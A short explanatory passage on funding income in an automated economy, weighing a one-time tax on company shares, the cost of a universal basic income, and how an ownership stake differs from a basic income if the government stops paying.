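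A one-time tax on shares would partly avoid Albrecht's objection that taxing capital discourages investment, because it can't change investments people have already made. Sanders's bill would lose some of this advantage, since each new company would owe half its equity once it reached $200 million in sales. Investors in start-ups would take that into account, and some companies might stay below the threshold or move their sales elsewhere.

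A basic income of $15,000 a year for 340 million people would cost $5.1 trillion, about a sixth of US output and roughly as much as the federal government now collects in total. Neither taxes nor a fund could easily provide that today. If automation doubled output, the same sum would be about a twelfth of it. The government could then pay a basic income as soon as it raised enough tax, while a fund would have to grow for decades or start out owning far more than AI shares.

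A basic income and an ownership stake differ most if the government stops paying. A person who lived on a basic income would have nothing the following month. Someone with $20,600 in assets she was free to sell could live on $15,000 a year for about 16 months, which might be long enough to reach the next election. If everyone tried to sell at once, though, the price would collapse, and the buyers would mostly be people who were already rich.
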